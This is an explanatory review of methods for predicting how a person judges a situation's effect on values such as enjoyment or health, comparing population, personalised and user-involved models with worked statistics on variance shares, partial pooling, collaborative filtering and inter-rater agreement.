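# Predicting How a Person Will Judge What Bears on Their Values: Population, Personalised and User-Involved Models

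## What is predicted, and three ways to predict it

A value-relevant judgement is a person's judgement of how a situation, an action or a text bears on a value, which is something people consider important in life, such as enjoyment, equality or health. Software that advises people, filters what they read or answers their questions often has to predict such judgements because it cannot ask its user about everything. This is difficult because people may judge the same thing differently. For example, Kola, Isufaj and Jonker (2022) observe in *Does Personalization Help?* that some people feel playing cards with friends promotes enjoyment of life, while others feel it demotes that value, though all of them might describe the situation in similar terms.

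Developers can respond to this disagreement by using one model for everybody, adapting a model to each person, or letting each person help build their own. The best choice depends on how much people differ and how much a system can infer about someone from the little they have told it.

### The importance of a value and the effect of a situation

Two friends may both care a great deal about enjoying life and still disagree about the card evening, because how important a value is to someone is separate from how a given situation affects it. Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2020), in *Grouping Situations Based on their Psychological Characteristics Gives Insight into Personal Values*, illustrate the difference with a holiday and a dinner. Someone who wants an exciting life will probably choose a holiday with that in mind, but that value will hardly matter when they choose between pizza and salad.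 Health does matter at dinner, because salad normally promotes health and pizza can demote it. More generally, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) says that values influence action when they are relevant in the context and important to the actor.

Kola and colleagues also give three statements that all seem to be about values: that Alice values achievement, that speaking at a conference promotes achievement for Alice, and that situations demanding a lot of intellect and duty usually promote achievement for people. A predictor has to get the second kind right. The first is about how important achievement is to Alice, and the third is a general pattern that may not hold for her.

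A support agent, meaning software that helps someone with daily decisions, needs both importance and effect. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score of an option = sum over all values of (importance of the value to the user × effect of the option on that value for the user)

The effect is +1 if the option promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if it does neither. Suppose a user gives enjoyment an importance of 5 and health an importance of 2. A card evening that promotes enjoyment and does not affect health scores 5, and a walk that promotes only health scores 2, so the agent should suggest cards. Suppose another user has the same priorities but finds cards tedious. The card evening now scores −5 and the walk still scores 2. An agent that has measured this user's priorities perfectly but assumes that everyone enjoys cards will recommend the worse option. The mistake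 also matters more when the value is more important to the user.

The same holds for a content filter. If a user cares strongly about respect, the filter should be strict, but strictness is of little use until the filter can predict which jokes this user would find disrespectful. The problem also arises for a reward model, which scores a language model's possible answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. One reader may think a blunt answer to a medical question promotes honesty and demotes kindness, while another finds nothing unkind in it. How a reader ranks honesty against kindness matters only once the model can predict whether that reader would find the answer unkind.

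Researchers have long studied how to find out which values matter to a person. The subject here is the effect.

### Values and labels

Any prediction of effects needs a list of values. Schwartz's list of ten basic values appears most often in this field. He defined basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's or group's life. The definitions below follow *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012).

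| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
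| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or violate norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

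The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as stimulation and self-direction, have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, in which each shade blends into the next and the lines between them are a matter of convenience. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle more finely, into 19 values. For instance, they split self-direction into thought and action, and universalism into concern for people, care for nature and tolerance. They also added humility. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer division.

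In that work, the questionnaire item on health had no consistent place on the circle of values. In 45% of 255 samples, it lay far from security, the value to which Schwartz had assigned it. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the meaning of health may vary considerably across cultures. Two people who disagree about whether a situation promotes health may therefore agree about the situation but mean different things by "health".

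Importance and effect also need different questions. One of Schwartz's questionnaires measures importance by describing a person ("She seeks every chance she can to have fun") and having respondents state how much that person resembles them. Such a description cannot be used to ask how an evening of cards affected someone's enjoyment. Kola and colleagues therefore named the value directly and had their 150 participants rate each situation's effect on it with a slider from −10 (fully demote) to 10 (fully promote).

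For prediction, researchers usually reduce such answers to three labels. A situation *promotes* a value if it helps the person achieve it, *demotes* the value if it prevents the person from achieving it, and otherwise *does not affect* it. Kola and colleagues (2022) counted slider positions of 4 and above as promoting, −4 and below as demoting, and everything between as no effect. This makes the task easier for a model but loses detail. Two people who choose 3 and 4 get different labels although they hardly disagree, while two who choose 4 and 10 get the same label.

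Each value needs its own label, because playing cards the night before an exam can promote enjoyment and demote achievement. Texts often need another label, because a social media post may *express* a value, such as tradition, without changing anything in its reader's life.

### What the model receives as input

A model can take text as input, such as a few sentences in which the user describes the evening. Text is easy to collect and preserves detail. But people seldom name the value at stake when they describe what happened, so such a model needs many labelled examples, as Kola and colleagues point out.

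The usual alternative is to rate the situation on a short list of psychological characteristics. Psychologists distinguish these from *cues*, the measurable facts of a situation, such as the place, the time and the number of people present. Cues can leave out what matters. If someone Alice dislikes joins her friends at the bar, the place, time and activity stay the same, but the evening may now demote pleasure for her. And helping a child with a school project and attending an important work meeting share almost no cues, but both may involve a high level of duty and intellect.

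Several lists of characteristics exist. The most common in research is DIAMONDS, by Rauthmann, Gallardo-Pujol and colleagues, in *The Situational Eight DIAMONDS*, who derived it with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose ratings rise and fall together. The name is an acronym of eight dimensions:

- **Duty**: someone has to do a job, and details matter.
- **Intellect**: the situation gives an opportunity to show intellectual capacity.
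- **Adversity**: someone faces criticism, blame or threat.
- **Mating**: potential romantic partners are present.
- **pOsitivity**: the situation is playful, simple and enjoyable.
- **Negativity**: the situation causes stress, frustration or anxiety.
- **Deception**: someone might be deceitful.
- **Sociality**: people can socialise and form or maintain close relationships.

*Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2021) gives the example of dinner with a friend, which might be low in Duty and high in Positivity and Sociality. A card game would often look similar. But one situation that participants reported in the 2020 study involved an accusation of cheating at cards, and it fell into the group with high Adversity.

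A model can learn much more easily from eight numbers than from free text, but someone has to supply them. The standard questionnaire has 24 statements per situation, and few users would fill it in every time. Positivity is also a problem because it already measures how enjoyable a situation is, while the reason for using these ratings as a common input is that people largely agree on them even where they disagree about values. Someone who finds cards tedious will presumably give the evening a lower Positivity rating, so the input will contain the disagreement about enjoyment before the model predicts anything.

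### Who supplies the ratings

Both the characteristics and the value labels may come from two kinds of rater. An *in situ* rating comes from the person who lived the situation, and an *ex situ* rating from someone who only read a description of it. A support agent should normally predict the in situ judgement, because it serves the person in the situation. Researchers nevertheless often rely on ex situ ratings, because they need many people to judge the same items in order to compare their judgements, and a written description makes this possible.

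*The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* (Kesberg and Keller, 2018) reports from earlier work that raters in a situation and raters outside it substantially agreed on the eight dimensions. This gives some reassurance about using outside raters' descriptions as input, but it doesn't show whether a reader can tell how the evening affected the player's enjoyment of life.

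Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, explain why the two may differ. They separate contact, what a person objectively encounters, from construal, how the person interprets it. Two commuters sit in the same traffic jam, and one feels trapped while the other listens to music and feels calm. Earlier studies treated ex situ ratings as a measure of contact and the gap between in situ and ex situ ratings as a measure of construal. Bauditz and colleagues object that participants describe only what they thought worth reporting, so their interpretation has already shaped the account the reader relies on. Someone who hated the card evening will probably mention the quarrel and leave out the jokes. Readers of that account may then agree with its writer more than fellow players would have.

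### Three kinds of model

A *population model* is trained on many people's labels and gives the same prediction for everyone. A *personalised model*'s prediction depends on data about the particular person, such as past labels, questionnaire answers or demographic traits. A *user-involved model* is a personalised model that the person helps to build by answering chosen queries, writing rules, giving reasons or correcting it. For the card evening, they might work as follows.

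| Model | Data | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Many people's labels for many situations | "Promotes enjoyment of life", for every user |
| Personalised | The same labels, plus this user's past labels for parties and board games | "Demotes enjoyment of life", for a user who disliked similar evenings |
| User-involved | The same labels, plus a rule from the user: card games are no fun when we play for money | "Demotes" if there is money on the table, otherwise "promotes" |

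Queries usually work by active learning, in which the model selects the items that the user labels next. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a birthday party promotes enjoyment for this user, but for the card evening it gives 36% to "promotes", 34% to "demotes" and 30% to "does not affect". A label for the party would probably improve the model little, so the model selects the card evening. After the user labels it, the model is retrained with the new label and selects the next item with an uncertain prediction. Kola and colleagues tested this procedure against a population model, with enjoyment of life as the value and ex situ labels.

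A user's correction can carry more information than a label. Kola, Jonker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents*, imagine an agent that advises its user against a party because parties usually lead to smoking, which harms health. The user replies that the venue is non-smoking. The reply overturns the prediction for this party and gives the agent a reason it can apply to later parties.

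The boundaries between these kinds of model are loose. A model may be personalised without the user's knowledge, as when a service adapts to what someone clicks on. A user may also help to build a model that everybody shares. If the agent's developer adds the non-smoking venue to a common database, one person's correction changes the advice for everyone. And a population model gives two users the same prediction only if their inputs are the same. If each user rates the card evening on the eight dimensions, their predictions may differ even though the model has no other data about either of them.

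If a user-involved model does better than a population model, the gain may come from having any labels from the user, or from the choice of questions. To tell which, an experimenter needs to compare the user-involved model with a personalised model that uses the same number of labels from the same user on randomly chosen items.

### Accuracy, fairness and acceptability

*Accuracy* here means how often a model's prediction matches the user's own judgement on items that the model did not see in training. A model may match the consensus label, which is the average or majority of several people's labels, and still be wrong about the user. Accuracy also needs a baseline. If a user says that 70% of situations promote enjoyment, a predictor that always answers "promotes" is right 70% of the time without having learned what distinguishes one situation from another.

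*Fairness* concerns how accuracy and effort are distributed across people. Suppose that 90 out of 100 users enjoy card evenings. A population model that predicts enjoyment for everyone is 90% accurate, but all its errors fall on the other ten. If those ten are also in the minority on other items, the model will be wrong about them more often than about other users. A personalised model may correct this, or it may be most accurate for the people who have supplied the most data. A user-involved model requires users' time, and some have less to give than others.

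*Acceptability* is whether people are willing to have a system predict their judgements in a given way, and to keep using it. It depends on what data the system collects, how much work it requires, and whether users can understand and correct the result. A more accurate model may be less acceptable. If users must keep a diary of every evening with friends, for example, they might refuse and prefer a cruder model with rules they can read and change.

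## What statistics says about when a personal model should win

A personal model should predict a person's ratings better than a population model if people differ in stable ways and the personal model has enough data to learn how that person differs. Statisticians can measure both conditions by splitting a rating into parts and working out which parts each model could predict.

### The parts of a rating

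Suppose people use the slider from −10 to 10 to rate how much situations promote enjoyment of life. One person's rating of one situation is then a sum:

rating = general mean + situation effect + person effect + person-by-situation effect + momentary noise

The *general mean* is the average rating over all people and situations. The *situation effect* is how much higher or lower than that mean people on average rate this situation. The *person effect* is how much higher or lower than the mean this person rates situations in general. The *person-by-situation effect* is this person's stable reaction to this situation that the first three terms don't explain. *Momentary noise* is whatever would change if the same person rated the same situation again, perhaps because of mood or inattention.

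In this invented example, Alice finds card games tedious. The general mean is 3, people rate card evenings 2 points above it, and Alice rates most things 1 point lower than others do. Her dislike of cards takes off another 5 points and a good mood adds 1, so she gives the evening a 0. A population model could at best predict 3 + 2 = 5. A model that includes Alice's general tendency could predict 4, and one that also includes her dislike of cards could predict −1. No model could have predicted the 1 point added by her mood.

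Researchers can separate all these parts only if people rate the same items more than once. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, asked participants to rate 84 voices or 84 faces twice each for one characteristic, such as age or trustworthiness. With only one rating of each, the researchers could not have distinguished a listener's lasting preference for a husky voice from random error. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* describes a design with two sessions that treats time as a further source of variation. If a judge gives higher ratings throughout the second session, researchers can then attribute the difference to the session rather than to noise.

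The person effect is harder to interpret. Lavan and Sutherland point out that someone who gives high ratings may really find people more attractive, or may just like the upper end of the scale. This difference matters for an agent that acts for Alice, though not for a model that only has to reproduce her ratings. If her low ratings only reflect how she uses the scale, she may enjoy her evenings as much as anyone.

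### What each model can reach

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely ratings spread. If the parts of a rating are unrelated to each other, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. The shares of variance below are invented, and real ones differ between kinds of judgement.

| Part | Share of variance | What a model needs to predict it |
|---|---|---|
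| Situation effect | 0.40 | Many people's labels |
| Person effect | 0.15 | This person's average deviation from other people |
| Person-by-situation effect | 0.25 | This person's reactions to particular kinds of situation |
| Momentary noise | 0.20 | Nothing would help |

A model's *explained variance* is the share of squared error it removes compared with always predicting the general mean. A perfect population model explains 0.40. Adding a personal offset, a single number that raises or lowers all predictions for one user, raises the maximum to 0.55. A full personal model, which also predicts how this user reacts to each situation, could reach 0.80.

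These ceilings apply only if a population model receives the same input for everyone. It could exceed 0.40 if its input were each user's own ratings of the situation's characteristics.

The noise adds the same amount of error to every model. *Model-sharing Games* (2020), a mathematical study of when learners gain by sharing a model, makes a similar point about its own error formula, where predicting single observations instead of their mean only adds a constant. The constant doesn't change which model is best, but it makes the differences between models look small. In the invented example, a perfect population model has a squared error of 0.60 and a perfect personal model has 0.20. The personal model has removed all the error that any model could, yet its error is still a third of the population model's.

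Whether the personal offset is useful depends on the task. A content filter must decide whether a joke is disrespectful enough to hide, so it matters if a user finds most jokes more disrespectful than other people do. An agent choosing between a card evening and a walk only needs to rank them. If Alice rates everything 1 point lower, the ranking stays the same. This is true even if the agent weighs several values, because each value's offset shifts all the options' scores equally. To improve the choice, a personal model has to learn the person-by-situation effect, which is also the hardest to learn.

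### What a few labels are worth

Suppose the population model is perfect and Alice has labelled *n* situations drawn at random. We can estimate her person effect by subtracting the model's prediction from each of her ratings and averaging the differences. This estimate will have some error, because each difference also contains a person-by-situation effect and noise. Together these have a variance of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 for one label, and 0.45/*n* for the average of *n* labels.

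*Partial pooling* corrects for this by multiplying the average difference by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding it to the population model's prediction. The best weight is

weight = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45/*n*)

The weight is the variance of real differences between people divided by the total variance of the averages. With three labels, it is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.5. If Alice's three ratings are on average 2 points below the predictions, the model lowers all its predictions for her by 1 point. With twelve labels, the weight is 0.8, and the same average difference would lower them by 1.6 points.

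With pooling, the explained variance is 0.40 + 0.15 × weight. Without pooling, the model adds the whole average difference, and the explained variance is 0.55 − 0.45/*n*.

| Labels from the user | Weight | Explained variance with pooling | Explained variance without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 (no offset) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
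| 12 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.535 | 0.53 |

Without pooling, a single label makes predictions for Alice much worse, since one bad evening lowers every later prediction. The model needs three of her labels to do as well as the population model does with none. With pooling, even one label helps a little on average, but after twelve labels pooling makes little difference.

Recommender systems, which predict what users will like, do much the same in practice. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, give the example of predicting Joe's rating of *Titanic*. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 lower than average, so the prediction is 3.9. To estimate an offset like Joe's, they add up his deviations and divide by the number of his ratings plus a constant, typically 10 for Netflix data. The estimated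 offset for someone with ten ratings is therefore half their average deviation. In the invented example, the corresponding constant is 0.45/0.15 = 3. The constant should be larger if people differ less from each other or if each rating is less informative.

A theoretical result in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) seems to leave no room for such compromises. The paper studies federated learning, in which many users or organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data. It compares one shared model with separate models that each use only one person's data. The bound on the shared model's error grows with the squared difference between people, while the bound for separate models grows as the number of labels per person falls. For any given level of difference, one of these two extremes is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no method can guarantee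 a worst-case error that shrinks at a faster rate.

However, the result concerns rates and ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal with only a few labels. With three labels in the invented example, ignoring the person effect and estimating it without pooling both give a squared error of 0.15. Pooling halves this to 0.075.

Pooling does not help everyone, though, and reporting only the average gain hides the exceptions. If person effects follow a normal distribution, then with three labels about 44% of people can expect slightly worse predictions from the pooled offset than from the population model. They are close to the average, so the offset mostly adds noise. About 8% of people would do better without pooling, because they differ so much from others that the model should have given their labels more weight.

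A model with only an offset cannot explain more than 0.55 of the variance, however many labels it has. To learn the person-by-situation effect, a model needs labels for relevant situations. Suppose Alice has rated one card evening and the model must predict her rating of an identical one. Her earlier rating contains information about both her person effect and her feelings about cards, and with the best weight on it the model explains 0.67 of the variance. With one rating of an unrelated situation, it would explain only 0.44. Most new situations fall between these extremes, so the gain depends on whether the model can identify which earlier situations are relevant.

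A user-involved model can look for this information directly. A rule from the user, such as the one about playing for money, covers a whole class of evenings. The formula above cannot measure how much such a rule helps, because it treats every piece of data as one more rating.

### Borrowing from like-minded people

A model can also learn about Alice from people who seem to share her tastes. This is called *collaborative filtering*, and it is a middle option between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. If people who disliked the same parties as Alice also disliked an escape room, the model can predict that she will too, even though she has never rated anything similar.

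Matrix factorisation is a common way to do this. As Koren and Bell explain, the method gives every item and every user a short list of numbers, which it learns from all the ratings together. One number might measure how much action a film has, and the matching number for a user would measure how much they like action. The model multiplies each pair of matching numbers, adds up the products, and adds the total to a baseline prediction like the one for Joe. Applied to situations, the method might learn that card evenings and escape rooms are both competitive and that Alice dislikes competition. It then needs to estimate only a few numbers for her instead of a separate reaction to every situation.

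A simpler method sorts people into clusters and trains one model for each. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 for person-by-situation effects comes from two equally large groups, one that likes competitive evenings and one that dislikes them just as much. Given everyone's group, a model could capture this 0.15 without a full model of each person. But if it puts Alice in the wrong group, its error is twice as large as if it had ignored the groups, and its squared error is four times as large. It would therefore have to place at least 75% of people correctly to do as well as a model that ignores the groups, unless it shrinks the groups' effects when the assignments are uncertain.

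In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) tested how many ratings this takes. They divided 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes into communities of 250. For each person, a strategy could compare the person's ratings of 5 to 75 jokes with the community's, and then predicted which of two jokes the person would find funnier. All pairs came from 25 other jokes.

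With few ratings, the best strategies were to average the whole community, or everyone whose ratings correlated positively with the person's. Averaging only the ten most similar people, or weighting everybody by similarity, began to beat the whole community's average once the person had rated about 15 jokes. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy, because someone who agrees with you about a few jokes may do so by chance. The strategies that relied mainly on averaging were best for more than 80% of people when each had given five ratings, but for only about 10% when each had given 75.

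These figures are averages, and the best strategy depended on the person. For people with mainstream tastes, the whole community's average predicted more than 70% of choices correctly, and looking for similar people added little. The community average did worse than chance for people with unusual tastes, who gained most from finding similar people, provided that others in the community shared their sense of humour. Because the task was to compare jokes, knowing that someone tends to rate everything as funny could not improve the predictions, so the gains must have come from the person-by-situation effect.

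The figure of 15 jokes can't be assumed to hold for value-relevant judgements. A joke takes seconds to rate, every participant had rated the same ones, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.11. If people agreed more, a personal model would offer less improvement over the average and would probably need more ratings to overtake it.

A cluster's shared model may also be more accurate for some members than for others. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) analyses groups whose shared estimate is an average weighted by how much data each member supplies. If Alice has supplied 10 labels and another user 90, the other user's data gets 90% of the weight, and Alice can expect the larger error.

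### Baselines for a claim of accuracy

A personalised model may therefore score well without having learned much about how a person's judgements differ from other people's. It may have learned which situations most people enjoy, or that this user answers "promotes" most of the time. Comparing it with simpler predictors shows what it has learned. The values in the table are for the invented example and assume unlimited data.

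| Baseline | Explained variance | Why a study needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Own-majority label (for numbers, the person's own mean) | 0.15 | To show that the model distinguishes between situations |
| Consensus label | 0.40 | To show that the model adds to what people agree on |
| Population model trained on the same kind of labels | at most 0.40 | To show that the gain comes from data about the person |
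| Retest consistency | 0.80 | To show how much any model could still gain |

The *own-majority baseline* always predicts the label Alice uses most, so it reflects her general tendency but gives a quarrel and a party the same label. The consensus label can differ between the two events, but it is the same for Alice as for everyone else. A model that beats only one of these baselines may have learned only what the other already captures.

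The consensus also has to be accurate. If a study averages five other people's labels, their personal reactions and noise do not cancel out completely. In the example, this adds a squared error of 0.60/5 = 0.12, so the consensus explains only 0.28 of the variance. A personalised model could then beat the consensus without doing better than a good population model. Researchers must also leave Alice's own label out of the average, because otherwise the baseline includes the label it is meant to predict.

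The population model should have the same inputs as the personalised one and learn from the same kind of labels. If the personalised model learns from in situ ratings and the population model from ex situ ones, the personalised model may win because readers misjudge how an evening felt, not because Alice is unusual. A fair comparison would also include the population model with a pooled personal offset. If the personalised model cannot beat that version, it has probably learned only Alice's general tendency, not her reactions to particular situations.

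A model cannot predict the part of an answer that changes at random, so a person's retest consistency limits how accurate the model can be. Jasberg and Sizov (2017) study this limit for recommender systems in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*. In their experiment, people rated the same film trailers several times, and only about a third always gave the same answer. The lowest error a system can expect depends on how much each person's ratings vary. Under squared error, the system reaches this minimum only by predicting the average rating the person would give if asked repeatedly.

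For this reason, a good model can match someone's answers more often than that person's own earlier answers do. Suppose that whenever someone asks Alice about card evenings, she answers "promotes" with a probability of 80% and "demotes" otherwise. Two of her answers agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, but a model that always predicts "promotes" is right 80% of the time. Alternatively, she might be certain about 36% of situations and answer at random about the rest. Her answers would still agree 68% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that. With two labels, a retest rate of 68% therefore puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy somewhere between 68% and 80%, and repeating the questions more times would narrow the range.

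A study can also rank models wrongly when their scores are near the ceiling. Jasberg and Sizov defined three recommenders and scored them on each round of ratings. The optimal one did not always come first, even though the same people rated the same trailers in every round. If a personalised model leads by a percentage point, the reason may be the day on which its users happened to answer.

### Where the account is too simple

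The sum of effects suits ratings on a long scale better than the labels *promotes*, *demotes* and *does not affect*. Suppose a user rates everything 3 points lower than others do, and the label *promotes* starts at 4. A party that others rate 9 gets a 6 and keeps its label. A dinner that others rate 5 gets a 2, which changes its label to *does not affect*. The user's general tendency is the same in both cases, but the labels make it look like a special reaction to dinners. Researchers can avoid this by modelling an underlying rating, but they then have to estimate each person's cutoffs between labels.

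The response format and the choice of items can also change how much people seem to agree. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) reports that shared variance was higher with yes-or-no answers than with multi-point scales, and higher when the faces were more diverse. A study that asks about funerals and birthday parties will presumably find more agreement about enjoyment than one that asks only about dinners with friends. The variance shares depend on the people, items and response format studied, so a developer cannot assume they will hold in another application.

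The account also assumes that Alice has a stable judgement, which her answers measure with some noise. But she may never have considered whether her weekly card game promotes achievement, and may form a view only when the software asks. Answering twenty questions like this may then change how she answers the next twenty. In that case the early labels are not noisy measurements of her later judgement, and collecting more of them may not help. Koren and Bell add that tastes drift over time, so older ratings may mislead a model even if they were accurate when given. Retests do not reliably separate noise from real change. After ten minutes Alice may simply repeat the answer she remembers, and after a year she may have changed her mind for good reasons, which the analysis will count as noise.

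Finally, the formulas treat both the labelled situations and the people as random samples, but users choose what to rate. In the Netflix data, 99% of possible ratings were missing, and according to Koren and Bell, knowing which films each user had rated improved predictions considerably. If Alice reports only evenings that went badly, the model will overestimate how negative she is. Active learning also selects situations non-randomly, so Alice's average deviation on them may differ from her average elsewhere.

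A study's participants may also differ from the model's future users. Lavan and Sutherland recruited native German speakers online and excluded anyone who gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. Such rules remove careless participants, but they may also remove people who sincerely give the same answer to most items, and whose own-majority baseline would be hard to beat. If participants resemble each other more than future users do, the study will underestimate the person effect and the model will pool too strongly. A user from a group the study left out will then have to supply more labels than others before the model stops treating them as average.

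## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

A personal model can help only if people differ in stable ways. To find out whether they do, researchers need to measure both *inter-rater agreement* (how closely different people's labels for the same items match) and each person's retest consistency, but they often measure only agreement.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between numerical ratings is correlation, which shows whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. People whose ratings are highly correlated may still give the same situations different labels. Suppose Alice rates the effect of three situations on enjoyment as 0, 2 and 6, and her friend rates them 4, 6 and 10. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, because the friend's ratings are always 4 points higher. But if a rating of 4 or more counts as *promotes*, the friend thinks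 all three situations promote enjoyment and Alice thinks only the third does.

The meaning of a published correlation also depends on whether it compares individuals or averages. If two individuals' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, the averages of two groups of ten people will correlate at about 0.8, because averaging partly cancels out personal reactions and noise. The higher figure is a poor guide to how well one person's rating predicts another's.

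For labels, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Observed agreement* is the share of pairs of labels for the same item that match. *Chance agreement* is the share of pairs that would match if we drew labels at random from the whole study. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. In this invented example, three readers label four situations.

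| Situation | Labels | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Party | 3 promotes | 3 of 3 |
| Quarrel | 3 demotes | 3 of 3 |
| Card evening | 2 promotes, 1 demotes | 1 of 3 |
| Dinner | 2 promotes, 1 does not affect | 1 of 3 |

Eight of the 12 pairs match, so observed agreement is 8/12. Of the 12 labels, 7 are *promotes*, 4 are *demotes* and 1 is *does not affect*, so chance agreement is (7/12)² + (4/12)² + (1/12)² = 5.5/12. Kappa is therefore (8 − 5.5)/(12 − 5.5) = 0.38.

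If a second party that all three readers enjoy replaces the quarrel, eight of the 12 pairs still match, but 10 of the 12 labels are now *promotes*, and chance agreement rises to 8.5/12. Kappa falls to −0.14, although the readers disagree about the same two situations as before. So a low kappa may mean only that most items in a study deserve the same label, and kappas from studies with different items are hard to compare.

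### Agreement about situations

People seem to agree fairly well about what a situation is like. Rauthmann and colleagues, who developed the DIAMONDS list, asked participants to rate written descriptions of situations on its eight dimensions. Kola and colleagues describe the correlation between different participants' ratings as moderately strong and take this as a sign of high agreement. By comparison, two people's ratings of jokes correlated at only 0.11 on average in the data that Analytis and colleagues studied.

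A moderately strong correlation still leaves room for personal interpretation. Rauthmann and Sherman (2018), in *Toward a Research Agenda for the Study of Situation Perceptions*, describe two competing traditions in psychology, one stressing the meanings of situations that people share and the other those that differ from person to person. They propose measuring both by splitting the variance of situation ratings.

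People can also agree about a situation's characteristics but disagree about its effect on a value. Two people may enjoy their evenings equally on average, with one happiest at parties and the other at quiet dinners. Both can see that a party is more sociable than a dinner for two, but sociability affects their enjoyment differently. A model that receives only the situation's characteristics will make the same prediction for both people.

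There is some evidence that people also agree about effects on values, at least in a narrow domain. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) studied location-sharing software in which a user's commitments to share data can conflict. They asked users which values mattered to them and how different commitments affected those values, then used the answers to resolve the conflicts. Kola and colleagues report that people in this study were fairly consistent about the effects, but object that the researchers had designed the activities, which covered only a small part of life.

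This limits what the finding can show about everyday situations. A designed activity often has an obvious purpose. For example, most people would probably say that letting a parent see where a child is promotes safety. An evening of cards has no such purpose, and its effect depends on the company, the stakes and the player's taste. A population model might therefore work well for location sharing and badly for leisure, even with the same users.

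### Predicting which arguments people will label differently

If agreement varies this much between items, it would help to know in advance which ones people will disagree about. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried to predict this for arguments on controversial topics. An argument in their data favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this argument with universalism, since such a system gives everyone equal opportunities, while another might connect it with achievement and personal security, since the system could solve problems more effectively.

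The data set contains 9,324 arguments. Homayounirad and colleagues chose the four of its 39 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common, and limited the study to eight frequently used values. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if at least one annotator's label differed from the others'.

They then compared two ways of predicting whether annotators would disagree about an argument. The indirect approach predicts each annotator's label and flags the argument if the predictions differ. The direct approach trains a model on whether the annotators disagreed, without predicting their individual labels. The researchers scored both with F1, which combines the share of flagged arguments that were contested with the share of contested arguments that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1.

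| Approach | F1 |
|---|---|
| Indirect, through each annotator's predicted labels | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Direct | 0.65 to 0.80 |

The best result came from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight language model. The same model didn't help the indirect approach, where it scored only 0.30.

The indirect approach may do badly because it needs several correct predictions at once. If a model is right about each of the four annotators 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it is right about all four only 52% of the time. One wrong prediction can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the approaches, because Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct approach by adding paraphrased arguments, which they could not do for the indirect approach.

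The result suggests a simple way for a support agent to decide when to ask the user. The agent could use a population model's label where it expects people to agree, and ask where it expects them to differ. The direct model does not predict which side the user will take, so the agent would still need the user's answer or a personalised model.

Homayounirad and colleagues also found more disagreement about some values than others. They suggest that achievement is more subjective than universalism because it depends on individual goals, while universalism rests on more widely shared principles. This is plausible, but the counting rule could also explain the difference. If all four annotators agree that an argument has nothing to do with a value, that counts as agreement, so values that annotators rarely use will seem less subjective.

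### Why disagreement may not reflect a difference in outlook

Counting a single dissent as subjectivity also makes the measure sensitive to carelessness. Suppose the four annotators would agree about every argument if they read it carefully, but each independently gives the wrong label 5% of the time. About 19% of the arguments would look subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that noise can be mistaken for subjectivity, and point to earlier work in which annotators discussed their labels or researchers checked whether annotators' explanations were valid.

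Vague value words are harder to correct for, because careful readers may understand them differently. In the earlier argument for a multi-party system, both annotators might accept that better problem-solving makes citizens safer, but only one might think the connection direct enough to count as security. They would then disagree about the labelling task, not about politics or safety. Adding annotators would not remove this disagreement, though clearer instructions might. The same could happen when users answer a software prompt about whether a card evening promotes "enjoyment of life". One user might consider only how much fun the evening was, and another whether such evenings make life as a whole more enjoyable.

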